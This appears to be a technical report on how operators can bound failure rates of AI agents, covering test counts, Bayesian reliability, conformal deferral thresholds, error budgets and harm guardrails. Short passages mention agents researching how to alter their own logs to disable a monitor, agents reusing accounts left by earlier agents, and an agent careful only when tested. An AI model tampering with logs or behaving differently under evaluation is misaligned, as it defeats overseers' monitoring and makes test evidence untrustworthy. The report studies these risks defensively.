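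Copies of an agent also share their hidden faults. If each of 1,000 aircraft independently has a one in a thousand chance of a hidden failure, about one aircraft is in danger at any time. If 1,000 agents run on the same weights, and those weights have a one in a thousand chance of a hidden fault, either all of the agents are in danger or none are.

A mechanic can inspect a valve to find out whether it works, but no comparable inspection can rule out hidden flaws in an agent, because a flaw may appear only with an input that nobody has tried. In this respect an agent is more like a pilot, and the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by flight or maintenance crews. It asks manufacturers to check that people will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. A similar check would suit the people who review the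 decisions an agent defers.

The FAA also excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events covered by its safety assessments. For agents, this exclusion would leave out an important risk. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents researched ways to alter their own logs, and doing so could have disabled a monitor that relied on those logs. A risk estimate that treated the monitor's failure and the agents' misconduct as independent would then be far too low.

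One part of the aviation rule needs no estimate of how often hidden failures occur. Manufacturers must normally eliminate a dangerous hidden failure or, if that is impractical, shorten the time it can persist. The rule waives this duty if the aircraft still meets the main safety limits when engineers assume the hidden failure has already happened. An operator can apply the same test to an agent by assuming the monitor is already broken and removing any permission that would then be too dangerous. For example, a payment system that blocks transfers above £500 will still block them when the monitor fails, as long as the agent cannot change the limit.

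## How much evidence would a rare-failure claim about an agent need?

An operator might claim that an agent fails dangerously less than once in a million demands. The most direct evidence for this would be a run of realistic demands without a failure, and the run would have to be very long because the claimed failures are so rare.

### Counting clean demands

Suppose an agent fails each demand with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of handling n demands in a row without failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if the failure probability were p or higher, a run of 3/p demands without failure would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of happening. An operator who sees such a run can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p.

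| Claimed limit | Failure-free evidence needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in a million per demand | 3 million demands |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 hours, or about 34 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The IEC standard has a similar table for software, which Daniels and Tudor reprint. For the strictest integrity level, the table lists 300,000 demands without a failure. This is ten times what the rule gives for that level's upper limit, because the table uses the lower end of each band.

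An agent must be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing the test, which requires 30,000 demands without a failure. If its true failure probability is exactly one in 10,000, it will pass only 5 per cent of the time. If the true figure is one in 100,000, it will pass 74 per cent of the time. An operator could plan from the start to tolerate one failure, but the same claim would then need about 47,000 demands.

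The same arithmetic applies to research on language models. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) presents a method that abandons agent runs early when they seem likely to fail. However good the method is, it takes about 299 successful runs to certify that it keeps at least 99 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. With the 114 successes available, the highest certifiable share was about 97.4 per cent.

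*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 outputs per model typically contained no failure. By the 3/p rule, 2,000 clean outputs support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 670. Those outputs could not show whether further training on secure examples had made failures rarer. The paper instead measures a failure under conditions that make it common, then infers how often it happens when it is rare. This could save a lot of testing, but it estimates the rate of a failure that the tester has already specified, at a given prompt, so it doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought of.

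Testing a task in stages can also support a stronger claim from the same number of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses tests of dangerous abilities in two Gemini models by Phuong and colleagues, in which the event to rule out was the agent's success. One task had four milestones. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared state at each milestone, and every run failed. The reanalysis concludes, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that there is at most a 1 per cent chance that at least one of 166 independent attempts at the whole task would succeed.

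That is a limit of about one in 16,600 per attempt, from 40 runs of each model. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would support a limit of only about 9 per cent. The lower limit comes from multiplying four small probabilities, which is valid only if success depends on passing all four milestones and runs from a prepared state are representative. This method does not help with a failure that takes one step, such as deleting a database.

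### Can other evidence fill the gap?

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether testing combined with other evidence could support limits such as one failure in a billion hours. They concluded that no available combination was enough for complex software.

To show how little a clean test proves, they consider an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for a further t hours is

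t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer gives the software an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million. The observer would give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours only after it had already survived a billion. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but needs an even chance of the software surviving a million, must more or less believe before the test starts that it will survive that long.

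Most software fails during testing, and engineers fix the faults they find. Reliability growth models use the times between these failures to estimate how reliable the software has become. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units at the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time. At the 130th failure, after 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimate grew less than fourfold while running time grew almost twelvefold.

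Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Good engineering practice is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a development method has met its target in all n previous uses, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the chance that the next product misses the target is still about 8 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini add that most methods have no such record, because hardly anyone has measured whether the resulting products met their reliability targets.

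Backup programs written by separate teams give less protection than they would if they failed independently, since a hard input tends to make several of them fail. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. A good track record followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini find that the improvement is not dramatic. Even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, they would not know it until it had been in use for a very long time. They can instead design the surrounding system so that the software need not be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines took this approach, assuming that no safety-critical software could have a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand.

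About twenty years later, the review *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found the basic message still valid. Requirements had since become stricter. The protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B reactor. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They had not, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

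The 1993 argument therefore does not rule out modest claims about agents. A busy service might handle 30,000 demands in a few days. Computing is also much cheaper now, so engineers can simulate far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

That doubt is serious for agents because correct behaviour is often hard to define. If the checker catches only one dangerous failure in ten, a claimed failure rate of one in a million needs 30 million clean results instead of 3 million. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the checker cannot recognise.

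### Starting from a partial belief

Experts usually know something about a system before they test it, but few can state a complete probability distribution for its failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state just one or two beliefs, then uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with those beliefs.

The idea grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B. The software-based part of its protection system was originally supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough, so the regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review found this would be sufficient. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that being fairly confident in the stricter figure justified treating the looser one as certain. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield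 and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, so that x is the expert's doubt. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

x + y − xy.

The claimed failure probability can never be smaller than the doubt x. To claim one in 1,000 from a belief about one in 10,000, the expert must be 99.91 per cent confident in that belief.

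Clean demands quickly improve the result, because a system that always fails could not have produced them. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst case now puts all the doubt on a single failure probability z, somewhat above y. It must be high enough to do damage but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the tests. After n clean demands, the chance of failure on the next one is at most

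[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿy + x(1 − z)ⁿz] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

with z chosen to make the expression as large as possible. For an expert who is 99 per cent confident in one in 2,000, the bound starts at about one in 95. Fifty clean demands improve it to about one in 1,750.

The next table applies the formula to an agent. It shows how many demands in a row an operator needs without a failure before treating the chance of failure on the next demand as at most two in a million.

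| Initial confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 3,700 |
| 95 per cent | 19,000 |
| 50 per cent | 280,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 million |

By the 3/p rule, 3,700 demands without a failure would alone support a limit of only about one in 1,200. Nearly all of the claim in the first row comes from the initial belief, so a reviewer should ask what justifies the 99 per cent. The method is useful mainly because it shows this dependence.

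However long the system runs without failure, the bound cannot fall below y, here one in a million. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. Enough failure-free demands can then support any bound, however small. They think an expert could reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple system with some formal verification. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that it is plausible for machine-learning models, because their failures are "too easy to find". An operator might therefore use this argument for a program that blocks large payments, but hardly for the agent that requests them.

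Researchers have since extended the method. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses it to estimate how often an underwater robot in an unsafe state would go on to fail catastrophically. The bound above applies only to the next demand, and the worst case for a long period of operation is different. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future.

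### A matching limit for calibration

Split conformal methods, which set a threshold once from a calibration sample, have a similar limit. If n past cases and one new case are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring worse than every past case. Even a threshold set at the worst past score will miss the new case with that probability.

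For a target error rate α and n calibration cases, the method's cut-off is the past score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. When α is below 1/(n + 1), this rank is n + 1, and no such score exists. The method then uses an infinite cut-off, as Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) explain in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. This cut-off rules out no answers, so the agent always defers. A target of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, and one in a million needs at least 999,999.

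Those minimum samples give only a marginal guarantee, which is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For independent cases with continuous scores, Ramos and colleagues give the exact distribution of one sample's coverage, which is a beta distribution. With 9,999 cases and a target of one in 10,000, about 37 per cent of samples yield a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. Reducing that share to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 cases, the same number the 3/p rule gives.

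### What clustering does to the count

These counts assume independent cases, but an agent's actions come in sessions. One misunderstood instruction can spoil many actions in a row, and a hundred actions in an easy session may provide little more evidence than ten.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. If each session has m actions and the correlation between failures in the same session is ρ, the design effect is

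1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 actions per session and a correlation of 0.1 between actions in the same session, the design effect is 10.9. Dividing 30,000 actions by 10.9 gives the equivalent of roughly 2,750 independent actions, which support an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 900 instead of one in 10,000.

Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that when a threshold is estimated from clustered data, the same factor multiplies the variance of its coverage, the share of the population below the threshold. The factor depends on how strongly cases within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. This correlation can differ from the correlation between their scores, and it can change with the threshold. In one experiment, Noonan sampled whole documents containing about 1,000 sentences in total. These were worth about 217 independent sentences for estimating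 the median score and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

Noonan warns that the adjusted sample size describes variance to a first approximation and cannot replace the sample size in a guarantee. The theorem assumes independent groups and a fixed target, so it does not cover targets that approach zero or one as the sample grows.

The chance of a clean test, one with no failures, depends on how failures cluster as well as on their correlation. Suppose an agent fails on one action in 10,000, and the operator tests it on 300 sessions of 100 actions. If failures are independent, the chance of a clean test is 5 per cent. If failures within a session have a correlation of 0.1, every session with a failure might contain about 11 of them. Such sessions would be rare, and the chance of a clean test would be 76 per cent. The same correlation might instead mean that nine failures in ten occur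 alone and the rest come from sessions in which every action fails. The chance would then be about 7 per cent. The figure of 2,750 fits the first pattern but is too pessimistic for the second.

An operator who has seen no failures cannot tell which pattern applies or estimate the correlation. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated tests and warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

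The simplest safe choice is to count sessions instead of actions. If sessions are independent, 300 without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of sessions contain one, even if actions within a session depend on each other. If sessions are also equally long, the share of actions that fail cannot exceed the share of sessions with a failure, so the same limit holds per action. This limit is a hundred times looser than the one in 10,000 from the raw count of actions.

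For calibration, Noonan gives a guarantee that allows any dependence within groups, but it is even looser. With these 300 sessions and 95 per cent confidence, it cannot certify an error rate below about 7 per cent. The sessions themselves may not be independent either. In the AISI incident, for example, agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### Why old evidence loses value

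A developer may replace the agent's underlying model before the operator has finished collecting evidence. At 10,000 decisions a day, it takes 300 days to observe 3 million decisions without a failure. If the developer replaces the model every 90 days, each version makes 900,000 decisions, which support a failure-rate limit of about one in 300,000 at best.

Even a change meant to make the agent safer undermines the evidence from its earlier operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could reduce reliability by any amount. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the changed software for a long time. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, so the most informative failures tend to make the earlier data obsolete.

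An operator might argue that most updates are small, so the old record should still count as evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference can express this as a belief about the new version. If the last 18 updates all kept the failure probability at or below one in a million, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives 95 per cent confidence that the next one will too. The operator would then need 19,000 more demands without a failure to claim a failure probability of two in a million. But the operator probably doesn't know that all 18 updates met the limit, because showing this would have taken millions of demands per update.

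Evidence also weakens when the agent's work changes. Suppose 1 per cent of the 30,000 clean demands involved payments. Those 300 demands show only that the agent fails on fewer than 1 per cent of payments. If payments later grow to 20 per cent of demands, payment failures alone could affect up to 0.2 per cent of all demands, twenty times the original limit.

Testing may also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Daniels and Tudor describe a similar problem in ordinary software, where an attacker plants code that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. The software can then work normally for years while statistical models miss the danger.

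Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an agent is careful only during tests and would otherwise fail on one real demand in 1,000. This possibility alone gives a failure probability of one in 20,000, fifty times a limit of one in a million. Passing more tests would not reduce it, because the agent would pass them either way. The operator could instead collect evidence during real work, with a person approving each action before it takes effect. The inputs would be real and most failures would do no harm, although the agent might behave differently because someone is checking.

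### Guarantees that need no track record

A long-run average error guarantee does not require such evidence. An operator can start adaptive conformal inference with a target of one in a million and no test record, and the proof holds from the first round because it relies on the controller correcting after errors, not on errors being rare.

For the same reason, the proof doesn't establish when the first error will come or how bad it will be. If one agent makes a catastrophic error once in a billion decisions and another makes one once in a thousand, the second still has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 decisions without an error. If both agents do so, the controller under the earlier settings will have raised both levels from 0.01 to 0.06, allowing both agents more autonomy than they had at the start. Both have the same guarantee, and it would still hold if either agent's next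 decision were catastrophic.

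## Which stronger guarantees are available, and what do they cost?

Operators can choose among several guarantees that are stronger than a limit on long-run average error. Some limit errors at every moment of a deployment, some limit the chance that the next action does harm, and one aims to limit the chance of harm separately in each situation. These guarantees require the agent to defer more often or the operator to assume more about the world, and usually both.

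### Earning the right to act

Khosravi and Huo designed their method, Conformal Selective Acting, for cases like the hospital assistant described earlier. The agent defers every decision until the evidence shows that it can act safely. The controller has a list of possible thresholds, 15 in the experiments, and tests each one with an imaginary bet.

A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the agent's error rate at one threshold is below the target α. After each decision on which the agent would have acted at that threshold, the bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

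1 − λ(errₜ − α),

where λ is a stake chosen before the outcome is known. With α = 0.05 and the largest stake the method uses, a correct decision adds 2.6 per cent to the gambler's wealth and an error halves it. If the threshold is unsafe, so that the chance of error is always at least α, no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. Statisticians call a running total of this kind an e-process.

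A large fortune is therefore evidence that the threshold is safe, and Ville's inequality measures how strong that evidence is. If wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, its chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ, which happens with probability p. The average final wealth is then at least p/δ but cannot exceed 1, so p is at most δ. The inequality covers every round at once, so the operator can check the wealth after each decision without weakening the result.

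Testing 15 thresholds gives 15 chances of a false pass, so the method requires stronger evidence to pass each one. With δ = 0.05, the wealth must reach 600 instead of 20. The agent then acts at the loosest threshold that has passed.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released outputs stays below a ceiling at every moment. The ceiling is the sum of α, an allowance for drift, and a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of releases. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and no drift, the constants in their proof give a ceiling of 11.3 per cent after 1,000 releases, 7.6 per cent after 10,000 and 5.8 per cent after 100,000. A hospital with a strict 5 per cent limit would therefore have to set α well below 0.05.

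The method needs a program that checks every output, including those the agent does not release. A variant checks only a random sample but takes longer to approve a threshold. The theorem also assumes that looser thresholds are riskier and that a safe threshold stays safe, except for an allowed amount of drift. Under those assumptions with no drift, each release has at most a 5 per cent chance of error whatever happened before, so the chance of ten errors in a row is at most about one in ten trillion. But these assumptions rule out the sudden changes that cause bursts of errors.

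If such a change happens, the basic version can do worse than adaptive conformal inference, because it never withdraws approval from a threshold that has passed. In the earlier example of a coding agent and a changed interface, adaptive conformal inference forced the agent to defer after at most 53 errors. Under the basic version of Conformal Selective Acting, an agent whose confidence stayed high could keep making errors indefinitely. A second version withdraws all approvals on a fixed schedule, and Khosravi and Huo suggest doing so every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds in moderately changing conditions. A burst of errors could then last until the next restart. They also advise operators to watch for warning signs and restart early.

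Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart leads to about 100 to 400 rounds of deferral. That fits an error target of 20 per cent, at which their rule for sizing stakes needs about 100 error-free rounds to approve a threshold again. The rule needs about 2,200 at 5 per cent, which is longer than the suggested interval between restarts, and about 61,000 at 1 per cent. Part of this delay comes from cautious stakes. Staking everything each round would reduce the wait at 1 per cent to about 620 error-free rounds, but a single error would leave nothing to stake. Operators can shorten the wait by starting with data from before deployment, as Khosravi and Huo did in their experiments.

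Those experiments used eight sets of questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. At targets from 5 to 25 per cent, the method released between 29 and 72 per cent of the answers, and the final error rate among released answers was always below the target. Across 480 streams, the running error rate never exceeded its limit. Five simpler controllers, including adaptive conformal inference, exceeded it in every stream at the main targets. The comparison puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage because that method controls errors over all rounds, not just among released answers.

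In five further tests, the models kept training between rounds. With error targets from 15 to 40 per cent, the method again had no violations in 100 streams and released at least half of the answers. An error among the first few releases would push the running error rate above any of these targets, so the violation counts probably exclude an initial period. The live tests did have a burn-in of 500 rounds. If the counts exclude early rounds, they are weak evidence about early clusters of errors.

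Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders. The method had no violations in 160 streams, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 arrangements. These results contradict the abstract's claim that the method avoided total refusal in every test. None of the main tests used a target below 5 per cent.

### Never exceeding the budget

A hard running budget needs no statistical assumptions. If Mₜ is the number of errors in the first t rounds, the rule is

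Mₜ ≤ ⌊αt⌋ for every t,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Liu gives the example of an inspection line that must correct every fault it misses. The line earns enough money for one correction with every tenth part, and it cannot borrow against future earnings. With α = 0.1, the budget is zero for the first nine rounds, so the system must give nine prediction sets that contain every possible answer. An agent would defer nine times.

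After that, the simplest way to obey the rule is to defer whenever one more error would break it. Liu calculates how much larger this kind of caution makes prediction sets over a whole run, compared with those of an ideal predictor that knows the distribution of the data and misses with probability exactly α in every round. Even this ideal predictor would sometimes exceed the budget by chance.

The unavoidable cost depends on when the operator measures it.

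| Measure of total excess set size | Growth over T rounds | Value at T = 100,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total at an end date known in advance | log T | 12 |
| Largest expected total at any fixed date | T^(1/3) | 46 |
| Average, over runs, of the worst total in each run | √T | 316 |

The cube root comes from balancing two losses. A system that must be ready to continue at any time keeps a reserve of L unused errors. Keeping the reserve causes a loss proportional to L, because the system could have used those errors to give smaller sets. A small reserve forces the system to change its caution often, which causes a loss of about T/L² over the run. The two losses are equal when L is about T^(1/3). If the end date is known, the system can use up the reserve before then, which lowers the total loss to log T.

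All three totals grow more slowly than T, so the penalty per round approaches zero. The rates hold when the data are independent and come from one source, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from α. In a test on California house prices with a 10 per cent target, adaptive conformal inference exceeded the error budget in every run, by up to 12 errors. Adding the rule removed every violation and made the prediction intervals only 2.9 per cent longer with one forecasting model and 4.1 per cent longer with another.

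A hard running budget adds little burden once the early deferrals are over, but it does little to limit bursts of errors because unused budget carries over. After 20,000 clean rounds at a 1 per cent target, the agent has 200 unused errors. It earns two more during the burst, so it can make 202 errors in a row without breaking the rule. Adaptive conformal inference allowed 203 after 19,800 clean rounds.

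One of Liu's controllers does limit the reserve of unused error budget. At round 20,000 it keeps the reserve below 32 errors, so at most 32 errors can follow in a row. When the reserve grows too large, the controller reduces it partly by giving empty prediction sets, which are always wrong. Deliberate errors are acceptable in a theorem about averages, but no operator would want an agent to make them.

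An operator can instead cap the unused error allowance. Suppose the allowance grows by 0.01 each round up to a maximum of 5, each error reduces it by 1, and the agent must defer whenever the allowance is below 1. Any stretch of w rounds then contains at most 5 + 0.01w errors, or 15 in 1,000 rounds, whatever the data. The cap reduces the agent's autonomy somewhat after long periods without errors, and the rule still needs immediate feedback and a safe way to defer. It also ignores severity, so deleting a database counts the same as a minor mistake.

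### Why a very tight average is unstable

Keeping the error count close to its target at all times has another drawback. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies methods whose error count must stay within κT^(1−β) of the target, αT, after every number of rounds T. Here κ is a constant, and a larger β means tighter control. The count can differ from its target by at most κ when β = 1, as in adaptive conformal inference, and by at most κ√T when β = 1/2.

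They then study how such methods behave when each case is an independent draw from one source. Ideally, the chance of error would equal α in every round. Their measure adds up the gaps between α and the chance of error given everything seen so far. Learning the right threshold from past data makes this total grow like √T, even with no limit on the error count.

The limit interferes significantly with the predictor when it is tighter than the random variation in the error count. A predictor with a 10 per cent chance of error in each of 10,000 rounds will typically make between 970 and 1,030 errors. If the permitted range is much wider, the method can leave the predictor alone. If the range is only 10 errors either way, the count repeatedly reaches an edge, and the method must prevent an error or force one each time. A count confined to a range of width D reaches an edge in roughly one round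 in D, so the method intervenes about T/D times in T rounds. If D = T^(1−β), it intervenes about T^β times.

Gui and colleagues prove that the smallest possible total grows like √T for β up to 1/2 and like T^β above it. Adaptive conformal inference does worse, with a total that grows like T^((1+β)/2) when its step size shrinks at the matching rate, because every outcome moves its threshold even when nothing has changed. The table uses 100,000 rounds, a 10 per cent target and κ = 1, and omits the other constants.

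| β | Permitted difference in the error count | Longest possible run of errors | Smallest total instability | Total for adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,162 | about 7,000 | 316 | 1,778 |
| 0.5 | 316 | about 700 | 316 | 5,623 |
| 0.8 | 10 | about 22 | 10,000 | 31,623 |

The longest run of errors starts when the count is at the bottom of its range and ends when it reaches the top. Tight control shortens this run from 7,000 errors to 22, but the agent then alternates between too much and too little caution on ordinary days. With the settings used earlier for adaptive conformal inference, a single unlucky error lowers the level from 0.01 to about 0.005, even though the agent has not become less reliable.

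The paper's best method uses an ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only at the edges of the range. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 rounds, the error count always stayed within its limits. With β = 0.3, the overrides had almost no downside.

For safety, an operator needs only the upper limit, because too few errors do no harm. Gui and colleagues show that when the two limits differ, the looser one determines the rate. Combining a strict upper limit with a loose lower one therefore avoids the extra instability, but after a period with few errors, a later burst could occur without pushing the average above the upper limit.

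### Limiting the chance that the next action does harm

The methods so far adjust after errors, while others use a sample of past cases to set a limit in advance. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control, described earlier, to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score. If the score exceeds the limit, a second model chooses whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or stop the task. Both models evaluate the action against the user's original request and treat text on the screen as untrusted, since it may contain an attacker's instructions.

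The cut-off is the highest that satisfies the conformal risk control formula given earlier. The loss is 1 for each harmful action that the system would have executed and 0 for every other action. One test used 1,075 calibration cases and a 5 per cent target, which permits up to 52 harmful executions in the sample. If new actions resemble the sample, the chance that the next proposed action is both harmful and executed is at most 5 per cent.

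Feng and colleagues describe a 1 per cent target as allowing at most 1 per cent of autonomous actions to be harmful. Their formula gives a weaker guarantee, because it divides by all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. It therefore limits the error rate over all rounds rather than the rate over released outputs, as distinguished earlier. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call these rates marginal and selective deployment risk, respectively, and offer methods for controlling either when new cases resemble the calibration sample.

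Even a 1 per cent limit on harmful actions is high for a phone agent. If each task takes 20 steps, up to one task in five could include a harmful action. The limit also allows harmful actions to cluster, because it is an average over all the cases that might arise. If a bank app changed its layout, the agent might make a hundred wrong payments in one morning, and the assumption behind the guarantee would also have failed.

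Feng and colleagues compared CORA with AutoGLM, the agent it supervises, on 150 harmful tasks written by people. CORA scored 85 per cent for correct interventions, a measure that combines missed and needless ones, against 40 for AutoGLM alone. But its harm rate was slightly higher, at 4.37 per cent against 3.58, and its rate of needless intervention was 19 per cent against 1.6. On 150 harmless tasks, CORA's rate of needless intervention was only 0.4 per cent. With the two sets weighted equally, the harm rate was 2.19 per cent with CORA and 1.79 without it.

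So the experiment does not show that the safeguard reduced harm. The formal guarantee also did not cover the harmful tasks, because they came from a different source than the calibration sample. On 20 ordinary phone tasks, AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with CORA, so an agent can finish more of its tasks with a safeguard in place, although a difference of two tasks could easily be luck.

### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

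Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, consider an operator who has an old policy known to be safe enough and a new one that promises better results. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Their method limits how much more likely an action can become under the new policy. It gives action a in situation x a probability proportional to

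min(π_new(a | x), β π_safe(a | x)).

As β increases, the combined policy goes from matching the safe policy to matching the new one. (This β is unrelated to the one in the previous table.) Suppose the safe policy uses a risky command once in 1,000 decisions and the new policy uses it once in 10. With β = 5, the combined policy uses it about once in 180 decisions.

To choose β, the method reuses outcomes recorded under the safe policy. If the combined policy would take a recorded action twice as often as the safe policy, that action's outcome counts double. The method starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimated harm, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, would exceed the target α. It starts from the safe end because an operator who compared many policies and picked the least cautious one that looked safe would tend to pick one whose estimated risk was too low.

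If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α)ε.

The quantity ε measures the relative change in the chosen β if one calibration case were replaced. If that change averages 5 per cent, a 1 per cent target guarantees only a limit of about 6 per cent, so there must be enough data to keep β stable.

The cap on probabilities also holds in every situation, not just on average. With β = 5 in the example, no action becomes more than about 5.5 times as likely as it was under the safe policy. If the safe policy almost never deletes a database, the combined policy almost never does either. But the limit is relative to the safe policy, so it gives no protection if a changed interface makes that policy's usual action harmful.

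Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data for three prediction problems. It kept the rate of rule-breaking choices at the 20 per cent target while prediction errors fell. In simulated protein design, more than 80 per cent of the new policy's proposals were soon unusable without the method. The method held this rate down, and with fairly loose targets, above 60 per cent, it also produced slightly better designs, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. Nobody was at risk in these tests, and the targets were far above any rate an operator could accept for serious harm.

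The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration samples, and it assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. Prinster and colleagues say it is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy than to judging whether a particular action is safe.

### Bounding harm in each situation

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses that second question by proposing a guardrail. Before each action, the guardrail estimates an upper limit on the chance that the action will cause harm in the current situation, and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

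The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to theories that have predicted past observations well. Suppose one theory has 99.9 per cent of the weight and puts the chance of harm at one in a million, while another has 0.1 per cent of the weight and predicts certain harm. The weighted average is about one in 1,000, but if the second theory is true, the action is disastrous. The proposal is therefore to look for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic.

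Ville's inequality shows how low in weight the search must go. If the true theory is on the list, one divided by its weight does not grow on average, like the gambler's wealth. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight. With 1,000 theories that start with equal weight and δ = 0.01, that floor is one in 100,000. The guardrail can then block an action whenever any theory at or above the floor predicts too much harm.

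A simpler test uses only the weighted average. The true theory contributes its weight times its harm probability to that average, so the true chance of harm is at most the average divided by the true theory's weight. In this example, the guardrail could certify a risk of one in a million only if the average were below one in 100 billion. It would therefore block many actions, especially in unfamiliar situations, where few theories have been ruled out.

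In return, the bound applies to each decision and doesn't assume that the future resembles a calibration sample. An operator can therefore add up the bounds for each decision to bound the risk of a whole run. Fang's result, described earlier, shows that informative predictions can't have such bounds without assumptions about how conditions change. The Bayesian proposal avoids that obstacle by assuming that its list of theories contains the true one, including any sudden change that will happen. It also needs a definition of harm and a way to calculate the weights, which can't be calculated exactly for realistic sets of theories.

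Bengio and colleagues developed the idea further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for other agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it. The two papers set out theory and a research plan, but neither demonstrates a valid harm bound for a language-model agent in everyday use.

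The table compares these methods with the basic average. Its figures use a 1 per cent target unless they state another.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Protection against bursts | Cost in deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, by adaptive conformal inference | Prompt feedback; deferral never fails | Weak: 203 errors in a row after 19,800 clean rounds | Low, mostly after errors |
| Conformal Selective Acting | A reliable checker; safe thresholds stay safe, apart from limited drift | Strong while the assumptions hold; none after a sudden change until the next restart | All decisions until a threshold passes, which takes about 2,200 clean rounds at a 5 per cent target without earlier data |
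| Hard running budget | Prompt feedback; deferral never fails | Weak: 202 errors in a row after 20,000 clean rounds | The first 99 decisions, then little |
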